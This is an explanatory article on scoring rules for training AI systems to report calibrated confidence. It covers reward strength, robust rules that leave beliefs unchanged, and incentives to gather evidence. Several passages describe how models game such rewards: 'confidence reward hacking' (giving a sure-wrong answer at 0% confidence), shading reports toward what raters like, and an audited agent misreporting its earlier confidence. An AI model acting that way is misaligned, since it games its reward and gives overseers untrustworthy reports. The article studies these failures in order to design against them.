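# How Strongly to Reward Honesty When Training AI Systems to Report Calibrated Probabilities

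## Truthful probability reports, scoring rules and what "strength" means

A language model that answers a question can also state how likely the answer is to be right. To train it to do this well, developers can have the model give an answer and a number such as 70%, check whether the answer was right, and reward the model according to how well the number fitted the result. Forecasts work the same way, except that the checker has to wait for the event. In the 1950s, statisticians worked out which rewards make an honest number the best one to state. Scaling these rewards up or down doesn't change which number is best, but it can greatly affect what the system does before it states the number, so the strength of the reward is a design decision.

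A system's belief, p, is the probability that its own inference supports, given the evidence it has gathered. Its report, r, is the probability it states. A report is truthful when r = p, even if p is a poor estimate.

### Truthful, calibrated, informative

A report is truthful when it matches the system's belief, whereas calibration depends on how often the system's claims turn out to be true. If a system is calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% are true. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration as E[y | r = v] = v for every value v, where r is the reported probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

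A system's reports can be truthful without being calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a system is 90% confident in its answers to a class of questions but gets only 70% of them right. If it reports 0.9, it is truthful but badly calibrated. It could become calibrated by reporting 0.7, but it would then be misreporting its belief. Someone who sees only the reports and outcomes, which are usually all that is available with a neural network, cannot tell that 0.7 from an honest one.

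A forecast can be calibrated without being informative. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe such base-rate forecasts as "calibrated by construction" but often lacking sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are. Meteorologists have long distinguished these qualities. The lecture notes *Thordis Lectures* cite a 1993 paper in which Murphy sets three requirements for a forecast: consistency with the forecaster's judgment, correspondence with the observations, and information for the user.

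Probability reports can also be informative but poorly calibrated, roughly the opposite of the base-rate forecaster's. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, give a probability for each, and then try to solve them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its ratings were still informative, since it solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). The design accounts for part of the overconfidence, because the model kept only problems it rated at 50% or higher and so could never have reported 10%. A flat 10% on every problem would have been almost perfectly calibrated,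 but a mathematician deciding where to use computing time would rather have the model's reports.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the reports into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average report and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |average report in bin b − accuracy in bin b|

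In the conjecture study, ECE was 0.513. ECE has two weaknesses as a target. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result depends on the choice of bins. Also, the forecaster who says 30% every morning gets an ECE of about zero, so a system rewarded on ECE alone could do very well without giving useful forecasts.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns one report and one outcome into a number. The rule is proper if a reporter with belief p can never expect a better score than the one it gets from r = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Two rules dominate the work on language models, written here as losses, so that lower is better:

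- Brier (quadratic) loss: (r − y)²
- Logarithmic loss: −ln r if the claim proves true, −ln(1 − r) if it proves false

Flip the sign and they become rewards. Glenn Brier proposed the quadratic rule in 1950, and according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The logarithmic rule goes back to I. J. Good in 1952. (Some authors, Gneiting and Raftery among them, sum the Brier loss over both outcomes, which doubles every figure below.)

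If a system's belief in a claim is 0.7 and it reports 0.7, its Brier loss is 0.09 when the claim is true and 0.49 when it is false, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 0.9 instead, the two losses are 0.01 and 0.81. The expected loss rises to 0.25 because overstating reduces the loss by only 0.08 when the claim is true but adds 0.32 when it is false.

Other scoring rules that look just as sensible can reward exaggeration more than honesty. One such rule gives a reported probability r a score of r when the claim is true and 1 − r when it is false. A reporter who believes the probability is 0.7 then expects a score of 0.58 for reporting 0.7 and 0.70 for reporting 1. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the same linear score for continuous quantities and find it improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

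In general, the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². An honest reporter still has an expected loss of p(1 − p) because the outcome is uncertain, and misreporting adds (r − p)².

The average score over many forecasts splits in a similar way. Waghmare and Ziegel write it as miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the reports separate the cases), plus the uncertainty of the events themselves. For the conjectures, a rough calculation from the confidence bands that Khaitan and colleagues report gives 0.267 for miscalibration, 0.010 for discrimination and 0.093 for uncertainty. The total is 0.350, against the 0.351 they measured. Reporting 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093. So a proper rule rewards information as well as calibration, but the reward for information can be very small on hard problems with few successes.

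### What the scale changes

Multiplying the Brier rule by a positive scale β makes the expected loss βp(1 − p) + β(r − p)², which is still minimized at r = p. The same holds for every proper rule, and Waghmare and Ziegel accordingly treat rules that differ only by a positive factor as equivalent. A developer therefore cannot use properness to choose between β = 0.01 and β = 100.

β sets the size of the penalty for a misreport. An error of size d is penalized by βd², so small errors carry very small penalties. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.04 for an error of 0.2, 0.0025 for an error of 0.05, and 0.0001 for an error of 0.01. The penalty curve is flat at the truthful report, so any other pressure on the report will move it at least slightly.

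Suppose human raters like confident answers, and the total reward rises by s for each unit of overstatement. A system that overstates by d then gains sd and loses βd², so its best choice is d = s/(2β). With s = 0.1 and β = 1, it overstates by 0.05. A tenfold increase in β cuts this to 0.005, and no finite β brings it to zero. Without such pressure, the honest report is in theory optimal even at β = 0.001, but in actual training, reward differences that small would probably disappear in the noise.

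### Rewarding only correct answers

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes outputs with higher reward more likely. In the version developers use for reasoning models, the model writes several attempts at a question, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then updates the network's weights to raise the probability of the text that led to higher rewards. This works well for accuracy, but the reward doesn't depend on the reported probability r, so, as Fan and colleagues put it, nothing pushes a confident error down. Admitting ignorance also earns 0, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". OpenAI's 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the same criticism of how most benchmarks grade answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) observes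 that maximising expected reward can also leave most of the model's probability on a single output, even when several answers were plausible.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a correctness-only reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages of text. Afterwards it answered 63.0% correctly, with an ECE of 0.37 and a Brier loss of 0.37. A model with this accuracy would get about the same ECE and Brier loss if it claimed near-certainty on every answer, because its confidence would exceed its accuracy by about 37 points.

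Most of that overconfidence existed before training, though. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.53 on the same questions, which fell during training because accuracy rose from 39.7%. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. So in this experiment the correctness reward mainly failed to correct the overconfidence, and made it somewhat worse on unfamiliar questions.

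Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a clearer increase in confidence when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an RL algorithm that compares the rewards of several outputs to the same prompt. Average confidence on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They also prove that a correctness-only reward has its optimum where the model puts all its probability on one correct output. This theorem concerns the probability of the generated text, which can change separately from the confidence the model states in words.

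Calibration varies among frontier models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question answering by AI agents and found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four question types. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate at 82.7%, but Opus narrowly had the best Brier loss, and five models had a worse Brier loss than a random guesser who honestly reports 25%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training reward, so they provide little evidence about what caused the differences.

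### Three meanings of "strength"

An obvious repair is to add a scoring rule to the reward for correct answers, which is what Damani and colleagues do. With a weight on the added term, the reward is

y − k(r − y)²

where k is the calibration weight. It differs from β in what it changes. The scale β multiplies a whole scoring rule. The weight k sets an exchange rate between being right and being well calibrated, and doubling the entire reward leaves that rate where it was. At k = 1 and a belief of 0.7, the honest report earns 0.49 on average and a report of 0.9 earns 0.45. At k = 0.1 the same overstatement costs only 0.004, while a correct answer is still worth 1. A developer cannot simply raise k to fix that, because above k = 1 a deliberately wrong answer can start to pay, according to Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning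 for confidence calibration*.

"Strength" can also mean the rule's curvature, or how sharply the expected loss rises around the truth at a given probability. Tan and colleagues measure this by the expected reward a system loses when it reports r but believes p, which they call the miscalibration penalty. Under the Brier rule the penalty is (r − p)², so it depends only on the gap between report and belief. Under the logarithmic rule it also depends heavily on the belief itself.

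| Belief → report | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.082 |
| 0.500 → 0.509 | 0.00008 | 0.00016 |
| 0.990 → 0.999 | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

A result by Mark Schervish, cited by Gneiting and Raftery, explains the pattern. Any proper rule for a yes-or-no event is equivalent to a weighted collection of decisions. Each decision has a threshold q at which someone acting on the report would switch, such as taking an umbrella if the chance of rain is above q. Misreporting does harm only at thresholds between p and r. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic rule weights them by 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at q = 0.5 and about 101 at q = 0.99.

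Switching from the Brier rule to the logarithmic one therefore roughly doubles the penalty for a small error in the middle of the range, and multiplies the penalty for reporting 99.9% on a belief of 99% by more than 170, even if β and k stay the same. The table also shows that the logarithmic rule is asymmetric. From a belief of 0.7, it penalizes reporting 0.2 too high nearly twice as much as reporting 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues deliberately build families of proper rules that penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, or the reverse. An ideal reporter would ignore this asymmetry, but a system that can't hit its target exactly has a reason to err on the side with the smaller penalty.

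### What else the reward can change

Besides encouraging a truthful report, a reward can have four other effects. Three of them distort inference, meaning they change what the system investigates, concludes or answers.

The size of β affects how much evidence a system gathers. A system with a belief of 0.5 expects a Brier loss of 0.25β. If a search would move its belief to either 0.9 or 0.1, the expected loss afterwards is 0.09β, a reduction of 0.16β. The system gains by searching when that reduction outweighs the time or computation the search uses. A larger β therefore makes more searching worthwhile, and a small one may make none worthwhile, although the honest report is optimal in both cases. Gneiting and Raftery count "careful assessments" among the purposes of scoring rules. A developer may want the system to search more or less, so "distortion" is a neutral label here.

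A system that chooses its own answers and is rewarded only by a Brier score can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a 0% chance that it is correct. The reported probability is truthful and calibrated even though the answer is useless. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they report finding it on practical datasets under rewards that allow it.

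**Worse learning of the main task.** Here the right answer still gets the highest reward, but the calibration term interferes with learning it. Ma and colleagues argue that for an overconfident model, the update that improves accuracy conflicts with the update that reduces calibration error. On AIME 2024, they measured lower accuracy for two methods that combine the terms than for plain GRPO. The size of the effect is disputed. Damani and colleagues found a difference of under one point on HotpotQA, 62.1% against 63.0%.

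In **a shaded report**, the belief stays the same but the report moves away from it, as in the example of raters who like confidence. This is the only one of the effects that does not change the inference, and a higher β reduces it directly. It is also hard to diagnose. If a trained model starts reporting 80% where it used to report 90%, it may have become better at judging its own answers, or it may hold the same belief and have learned that a lower number earns more reward.

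## Rewards small enough to leave beliefs unchanged

A larger reward for accuracy gives people more reason to look up the answer, which is a problem when the aim is to find out what they already believe. Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, found this problem in an online survey of 3,696 people in Germany. They asked how much public schools spend per child each year (the answer was €7,400) and offered a randomly chosen group a bonus of about 33 cents for a roughly correct answer. The bonus raised the share of answers in the rewarded range from 37% to 50%. But 277 people in the bonus group gave a figure that matched one of the top Google results, compared with 50 in the group without a bonus. Encouraging people in a new sample to search, without offering a bonus, had almost the same effects.

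The bonus group was still more accurate two weeks later, when no bonus was offered, so the survey had changed the beliefs it was meant to measure.

In *Robust scoring rules*, the economist Elias Tsakas (2020) calls a scoring rule robust if its rewards are strong enough to make honesty optimal but too weak to make investigating worthwhile. Tsakas proves that such a rule exists under fairly mild assumptions about the cost of investigating.

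### What investigating costs

The model comes from rational inattention, a theory that Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) explain in *Rational Inattention* that people cannot process all the information available to them but can choose what to attend to and how closely. They accept some ignorance because removing it would take more attention than it is worth. Their choices track the facts more closely when the stakes are higher or information is easier to process.

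In Tsakas's version, a designer announces a scoring rule. The agent then decides how much to investigate, updates its belief and reports a probability. Once the truth is known, the designer pays the agent according to the rule. The agent's prior belief, p₀, is what it would have believed if nobody had asked.

The model represents an investigation by the beliefs it might lead to. The search in the earlier example moves an agent from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the prior, since an agent that expected its belief to average 0.6 after the search should already be at 0.6.

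The usual way to price an investigation uses Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is 0.693 at a belief of 0.5, 0.325 at 0.9 or 0.1, and zero at certainty. The cost of an investigation is κ times the expected fall in entropy, so the search above costs 0.368κ. A high κ represents an agent for whom attention takes a lot of effort, or a question that is hard to investigate. Tsakas notes that the cost can also be material, such as when a consumer buys a sample to try a product.

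Posterior-separable costs generalise this by replacing κH with any strictly concave function K (one that curves downward everywhere). The cost of an investigation is K at the prior minus the average of K at the possible later beliefs. If K is zero at 0 and 1, K(p) is the cost of learning the truth for certain from a belief of p.

Tsakas shows that a cost function has this form exactly when learning nothing costs nothing, learning anything costs something, and learning the whole truth costs the same in one step or in two. Shannon costs meet the third condition. Going from 0.5 to certainty costs 0.693κ, the same as going first to 0.9 or 0.1 (0.368κ) and then to certainty (0.325κ). Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call this class "uniformly posterior-separable" because the same K applies whatever the prior.

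### The 2κ limit

Write φ(p) for the score that an agent with belief p expects when it reports honestly. For the quadratic rule at scale β this is

φ(p) = α − βp(1 − p)

where α is a fixed payment. A rule is proper only if φ is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward. The reason is geometric. Each report r fixes two payments, one if the claim is true and one if it is false, and the straight line between them touches the graph of φ at r. An agent with belief p that reports r expects the height of that line at p. On a curve that bends upward, such lines lie below the curve except where they touch it, so the agent does best with r = p.

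The same convexity makes information valuable. The average of a convex function over two beliefs is higher than its value at their midpoint, so an agent at the midpoint expects a better score if it investigates and moves to one of the two beliefs. Any rule that gives a strict reason to be honest therefore also gives some reason to investigate. Under the quadratic rule, the benefit is β times the variance of the possible later beliefs, or 0.16β for the earlier example of a search that leads to 0.9 or 0.1.

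Subtracting the cost gives the agent's net gain, which is the average of K + φ at the later beliefs minus K + φ at the prior. If K + φ is strictly concave, the net gain is negative for every investigation at every prior. Tsakas's first lemma is that a proper rule is robust exactly when K + φ is strictly concave. So φ has to curve upward, but less than K curves downward.

For the quadratic rule with Shannon costs, the condition takes two lines to work out. The second derivatives are

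φ″(p) = 2β and κH″(p) = −κ/(p(1 − p))

The sum of the reward term, 2β, and the cost term must not be positive at any belief p. The cost term is closest to zero at p = 0.5, where it equals −4κ, so the condition is 2β ≤ 4κ, or **β ≤ 2κ**. This condition doesn't depend on the fixed payment α, so a designer can pay people as much as they like for taking part.

The limit on β comes from very small investigations near 0.5. Moving a belief from 0.5 to 0.5 ± d gains βd², but the investigation subtracts slightly more than 2κd². Larger investigations need a larger β to produce a net gain. For example, the search that leads to 0.9 or 0.1 produces one only when β is above 2.3κ.

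The same test gives a lower and sharper limit for the logarithmic rule, though this goes slightly beyond Tsakas's setting, which requires finite payments. An honest reporter's expected logarithmic score is −βH(p), so K + φ equals (κ − β)H(p). The agent doesn't investigate at all if β is below κ, and investigates until it is certain if β is above κ. There is no range of β in which it investigates only partway, because the rule's curvature is proportional to that of the Shannon cost at every belief.

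### Above the limit

Suppose a designer uses the quadratic rule with β = 3κ and the agent starts at 0.5. K + φ now dips in the middle and has a peak on either side. The best investigation leads to the two peaks, where the derivative of K + φ is zero:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (β/κ)(2p − 1)

A belief of 0.5 always solves this equation. Once β exceeds 2κ, there are two more solutions, and for β = 3κ they are about 0.07 and 0.93. By investigating until its belief reaches one of these values, the agent gains 0.553κ and loses 0.438κ, for a net gain of 0.115κ. It then truthfully reports 0.07 or 0.93, either of which is 0.43 away from the 0.5 the designer wanted.

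Solving the equation for other values shows how quickly this happens. (The last column gives p(1 − p), the Brier loss at β = 1 that an honest report of the final belief can expect.)

| Scale β | Belief after investigating, from a prior of 0.5 | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2κ or less | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2.1κ | 0.31 or 0.69 | 0.216 |
| 2.5κ | 0.14 or 0.86 | 0.124 |
| 3κ | 0.07 or 0.93 | 0.066 |
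| 4κ | 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.021 |

A scale only 5% over the limit of 2κ moves the belief by 0.19. A designer who aims for exactly 2κ and slightly overestimates κ will therefore get a badly distorted answer, so a scale well below 2κ is safer.

It is also hard to infer an agent's prior from its report. At β = 3κ, an agent with any prior between 0.07 and 0.93 investigates until its belief reaches one of those two values, and the prior affects only the odds of each. From a prior of 0.3, it ends at 0.93 about 27% of the time. Agents that start outside this range are already sure enough that they don't investigate, so their beliefs don't change. Surveying a population with moderate, varied opinions would therefore produce polarised reports.

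### Other cost functions and unknown costs

Tsakas proves in Theorem 1 that a robust rule exists for every posterior-separable cost function. The proof constructs one by turning the cost function K upside down and shrinking it, so that φ = −bK with b between 0 and 1. This φ is convex, and K + φ = (1 − b)K is still concave, so both requirements hold. With Shannon costs, this gives the logarithmic rule at a scale below κ, and the rule's penalties have no limit. To keep the payments finite, Tsakas applies the arctangent function to the slope of the curve, which makes the curve less steep near 0 and 1 without making it bend more sharply anywhere.

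The theorem doesn't guarantee that the robust rule will be a familiar one. In Tsakas's example, the cost function K(p) = p − p³ has almost no curvature near zero, so it assigns almost no cost to refining a belief about a very unlikely event. The quadratic rule has the same curvature everywhere, so K + φ has a second derivative of 2β − 6p. This is positive for every belief below β/3, however small β is, so no quadratic rule is exactly robust for this cost function.

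The damage is limited, though, because the agent's report is never off by more than β/2. An agent with a prior below β/2 investigates until its belief is either 0 or β/2, and any other agent does nothing. With β = 0.1 and a prior of 0.02, the agent has a 60% chance of ending at 0 and a 40% chance of ending at 0.05.

Tsakas's construction with b = ½ gives an exactly robust rule for the same cost function. Its reward is −r³ if the claim is false and −½(1 − 3r² + 2r³) if it is true. A small misreport of size d lowers the expected reward by about 1.5pd², which is almost zero when the belief p is near zero. For such beliefs, the rule avoids encouraging investigation by barely rewarding honesty.

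Theorem 2 shows that designers can use any proper scoring rule and, by multiplying it by a small enough positive number, keep reports as close as they want to the agents' prior beliefs. If agents may report only whole percentages, the best achievable guarantee is that reports will be within half a percentage point of those beliefs.

The theorem also covers a designer who knows only a probability distribution over the agent's costs. Suppose costs are Shannon and κ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A quadratic rule at scale β is robust for every agent with κ ≥ β/2, so β = 0.1 leaves the beliefs of at least 95% of agents unchanged.

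### How small is too small

The tiny reward that Theorem 2 seems to support works in the model because the agent optimises exactly, however little it would lose by misreporting. A person might not bother to optimise for so little, and RL has the noise problem mentioned earlier. Tsakas offers a theoretical benchmark and explicitly leaves practical implementation aside.

The limit on β becomes more costly once something else pulls on the report. Take the earlier case of raters who like confidence, where the reward rises by s for each unit of overstatement and the agent overstates by s/(2β). This pull doesn't change the value of investigating, at least for beliefs far enough from 0 and 1, so the limit stays at 2κ. A designer who keeps to it must then accept an overstatement of at least

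s/(4κ)

With κ = 0.05 and s = 0.01, β can be at most 0.1, and the agent overstates by at least 0.05. If s is 0.04, it overstates by at least 0.2. A larger β would bring the report closer to the belief, but it would also lead the agent to investigate, which would change the belief the designer asked about. To avoid this tradeoff, the designer can remove the pull toward overstating or make investigating harder.

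Tsakas also assumes that the agent knows its prior belief and can state it without effort, but people often have to work out what they think. A reward too small to motivate searching may also be too small to motivate recall, in which case the designer gets a careless guess. But paying more doesn't reliably help. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared two theoretically sound payment schemes with simply asking. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the study, the paid reports were no more accurate on average.

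### Whether real costs fit the model

The figure of 2κ depends on Shannon costs, which experiments contradict. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, found that people adjust their attention to incentives, but in a pattern that doesn't fit costs linear in entropy. In one of their experiments, people saw 100 balls and said whether 49 or 51 were red. A right answer earned between 5 and 95 "probability points", each of which raised the chance of a cash prize by one percentage point. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*. In their figures, accuracy is 67% at 5 points, 71% at 40, 72% at 70 and 75% at 95.

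With Shannon costs, the log-odds of a right answer in such a task should be proportional to the reward, so someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should make practically no mistakes for 95. In the pooled data, however, the κ that fits the accuracy at 95 points is about twelve times the κ that fits at 5. Differences between people could account for some of the gap, but *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* also reports that subjects responded less to incentives than the model implies. A designer therefore can't safely apply a κ estimated at one level of reward to another, and should treat 2κ as an illustration.

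The two theorems are less vulnerable because they assume only posterior separability. *Posterior Separable Cost of Information* describes that assumption as nearly universal in this literature and uses experimental data to show where it is and isn't compelling. Tsakas works out what happens when it fails. If some investigation is free, the agent does it under any proper rule, so shrinking the reward can't stop that investigation from moving the report away from the prior. If the cost also depends on the prior, and shrinks towards zero for agents whose prior is near 0, even an approximately robust rule may not exist, because agents with a low enough prior will find out the truth however small the reward.

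The limit hardly matters in tasks where effort can't improve a belief, because even a large reward will leave the belief roughly unchanged. Caplin and colleagues found no strong evidence that larger rewards improved people's attention when they judged the size of an angle. In Grewenig and colleagues' survey, a bonus made people spend about 20 seconds longer on a question about average earnings, but the answer was hard to look up and they were no more accurate.

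### When the prior belief is the one to ask for

Tsakas's main examples are campaigns. For instance, a company that wants to know what consumers think of its new product needs the opinion they hold in the shop, before a survey prompts them to read reviews. In another example, researchers use people's beliefs to explain their choices in a laboratory experiment, so they need the beliefs people held when they chose.

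A forecast is different, because whoever relies on it wants the best available probability. In the table above, raising β from 2κ to 3κ reduces the expected Brier loss from 0.250 to 0.066, which is an improvement for a designer who wants a forecast. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) accordingly looks for rules that encourage as much information-gathering as possible.

Tsakas writes about people, so applying the result to language models is an inference. The closest match to the laboratory case is an audit. Suppose an AI agent has approved a payment, and an auditor asks how confident the agent was at the time that the invoice was genuine. If training heavily rewarded accurate probabilities, the agent may have learned to check before stating any number. It could then look up the supplier and report 5%, even though its evidence at the time of approval supported 90%. This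 could happen even if the audit carries no reward, because the habit would come from training.

Limiting how much an AI system can investigate is probably better here than adjusting the size of the training reward. Without a length penalty, the system gives up almost nothing by reasoning longer, and a smaller reward doesn't help when there is nothing to give up. Unlike a survey company, an auditor of an AI system can switch off the search tools and cap the amount of reasoning. In the model's terms, this makes investigating harder instead of lowering β.

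Tsakas also discusses letting people investigate and then averaging the reports of many people with the same prior, preferences and costs. Such people are hard to recruit, whereas an auditor can run a thousand copies of a model. But the method also requires their findings to be independent, and the copies would all investigate the same fact. With β = 3κ and a prior of 0.3, the average report is 0.78 if the claim is true, with about 83% of the copies ending at 0.93, and 0.09 if it is false.

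## Rewards large enough to make a forecaster gather evidence

To get a good forecast, a designer must set the reward above the 2κ limit, so that the forecaster does some work before reporting. The extra work a larger reward produces depends on how the forecaster learns. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, by Eric Neyman, Georgy Noarov and Matthew Weinberg, works this out for an expert who learns by buying samples.

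### Buying coin flips

The expert has to state the probability that a coin will land heads tomorrow. The coin's bias θ, its true chance of heads, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Today the expert can flip the coin any number of times at a cost of c per flip. After n flips with k heads, the expert's belief is

p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

The expert's probability of heads is 1/2 before any flips and 2/3 after a single head. Tomorrow's flip then determines the expert's pay under a proper scoring rule. Neyman and colleagues compare this to how modern weather forecasters run a model 5 to 100 times from slightly different starting conditions and count the runs that produce rain. Each run is like a flip and takes a fixed amount of computing.

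The quadratic rule makes the arithmetic short, at least for an expert who fixes the number of flips in advance. (In the paper, the expert decides after each flip whether to continue.) At scale β, the expert's expected loss, including the cost of the flips, is

β/6 + β/(6(n + 2)) + cn

The first term comes from the randomness of tomorrow's flip, which remains even if the expert knows θ exactly. The second is the loss from imprecision, or β times the average squared gap between p and θ. Another flip is worth buying until the reduction in this loss falls to c, which gives

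(n + 2)² = β/(6c)

For c = 0.0001, the results are as follows. (Typical error is the root-mean-square gap between p and θ.)

| Scale β | Flips bought | Typical error | Expected Brier loss, before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18 | 0.091 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 39 | 0.064 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.045 | 0.169 |
| 16 | 161 | 0.032 | 0.168 |

Quadrupling the reward leads a forecaster to do about twice as much work gathering evidence, which reduces the typical error by only about 30%. Halving the error takes sixteen times the reward.

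The extra work would also be hard to see in the scores. Raising β from 1 to 4 doubles the number of flips but lowers the Brier loss by only 0.002, because nearly all of the loss comes from the randomness of tomorrow's flip. A designer who compared two groups of experts on different coins would need tens of thousands of forecasts from each group to detect the difference.

The first flip reduces the expected loss by β/36. With a penalty of 0.0001 per flip, an expert therefore makes no flips if β is below 0.0036, and reports 0.5.

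A larger reward can also make the expert gather too much evidence. If the designer pays for the flips, as a developer pays for an AI system's computing, and loses B for each unit of squared error, the designer wants to minimise B/(6(n + 2)) + cn. The expert chooses the n that does so when β = B. With B = 1, the designer's total loss is 0.0080 at β = 1, but about 0.0100 at β = 4 and 0.0101 at β = 0.25. Setting β = B only works if the expert also loses c per flip, which an AI system trained without a length penalty doesn't.

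### Rules that cost the same

Doubling the rewards in any scoring rule makes the expert work harder, so comparing rules of different shapes requires a limit on the rewards. Neyman and colleagues scale every rule so that an expert who never flips the coin scores 0 and an expert who knows θ exactly scores 1 on average.

How many flips the expert buys depends on the curvature of φ, the score that an honest expert expects. After n flips, one more flip moves the belief by roughly 1/n, and the expected gain is about θ(1 − θ)φ″(θ)/(2n²). The expert stops when this falls below c, after about

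n ≈ √(θ(1 − θ)φ″(θ)/(2c))

flips. Under the quadratic rule with β = 1 and c = 0.0001, this comes to about 50 flips for a fair coin and 22 for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time.

More flips mean a smaller error, and averaging the error over all possible biases gives what the paper calls the incentivization index:

Ind = ∫₀¹ (x(1 − x)/φ″(x))^(1/4) dx

When the cost per flip, c, is small, the expert's average error is proportional to c^(1/4) · Ind, so a lower index means a smaller error. The theorem covers only the limit as c goes to zero, but simulations with larger values of c gave qualitatively similar results.

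The quadratic rule has an index of 0.279 and the logarithmic rule 0.260. The lowest possible value is 0.253, and the paper derives the one rule that achieves it. For p above 0.5, the curvature of that rule is proportional to

p^(1/5)/(1 − p)^(7/5)

with the mirror image below 0.5. It is about 270 times as curved at 0.99 as at 0.5, compared with 25 times for the logarithmic rule. Curvature near 0 and 1 is cheap for the designer, because curvature at 0.99 raises the pay of a fully informed expert only for the few coins with a bias above 0.99. Like the logarithmic rule, the optimal rule has no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake.

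Using the optimal scoring rule helps, but only modestly. Error falls only with the fourth root of the reward, so matching the optimal rule's accuracy would take a reward about 1.5 times as large with the quadratic rule and about 1.13 times as large with the logarithmic rule. The quadratic rule beats the logarithmic one if the designer mainly wants to avoid very large errors, because it gives the expert more reason to sample coins with a bias near 0.5, where estimates vary most.

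### A kink at the prior

The shape of the scoring rule matters much more when each reward is capped. In peer grading, for example, students predict the mark a teacher will give another student's work, and can earn only up to a fixed number of points for each prediction. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) model a forecaster who either works and receives a signal or does nothing. They look for the proper rule, with all scores between 0 and 1, that gives the forecaster the strongest incentive to work.

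For a forecaster who starts at 0.5, the best rule gives a score of 1 if the report is on the same side of 0.5 as the outcome, and 0 otherwise. An honest forecaster's expected score is then p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, so the graph of φ is a V with its kink at 0.5. The search that leads to 0.9 or 0.1 raises the expected score by 0.4, compared with 0.16 under a quadratic rule with the same range, 1 − (r − y)². The ratio between the two gains is larger for weak evidence. A signal that moves the belief only to 0.6 or 0.4 adds 0.1 under the V-shaped rule and 0.01 under the quadratic one.

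The cap on rewards limits how much the slope of φ can change between 0 and 1. Both rules in this example use the full amount, but the quadratic rule spreads the change evenly over that range, while the V-shaped rule puts all of it at the prior, which is the forecaster's belief when it decides whether to gather evidence.

With any other prior, the rule amounts to a bet at the prior's odds. If the event has a prior probability of 10%, the forecaster earns 1 for reporting above 10% when it happens and 1/9 for reporting below 10% when it doesn't. Without further evidence, either report earns 0.1 on average.

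The V-shaped rule gives a stronger incentive to gather evidence but a weaker incentive to report truthfully. A forecaster with a belief of 0.9 expects to earn 0.9 from any report above 0.5, so it has no reason to report 0.9 instead of 0.6. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, and the designer learns only whether the forecaster's belief is above or below 0.5. The pure V-shaped rule is therefore a poor choice for training a system to report calibrated probabilities.

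Li and colleagues note that adding a small amount of a strictly proper rule fixes this in theory. For example, a mixture of 95% V-shaped and 5% quadratic still makes the search worth 0.388. But within each side of the V, only the quadratic part rewards honesty, with β = 0.05. If human raters favor confidence enough to add 0.01 to the reward per unit of overstatement, the forecaster overstates by 0.1, compared with 0.005 under a full quadratic rule.

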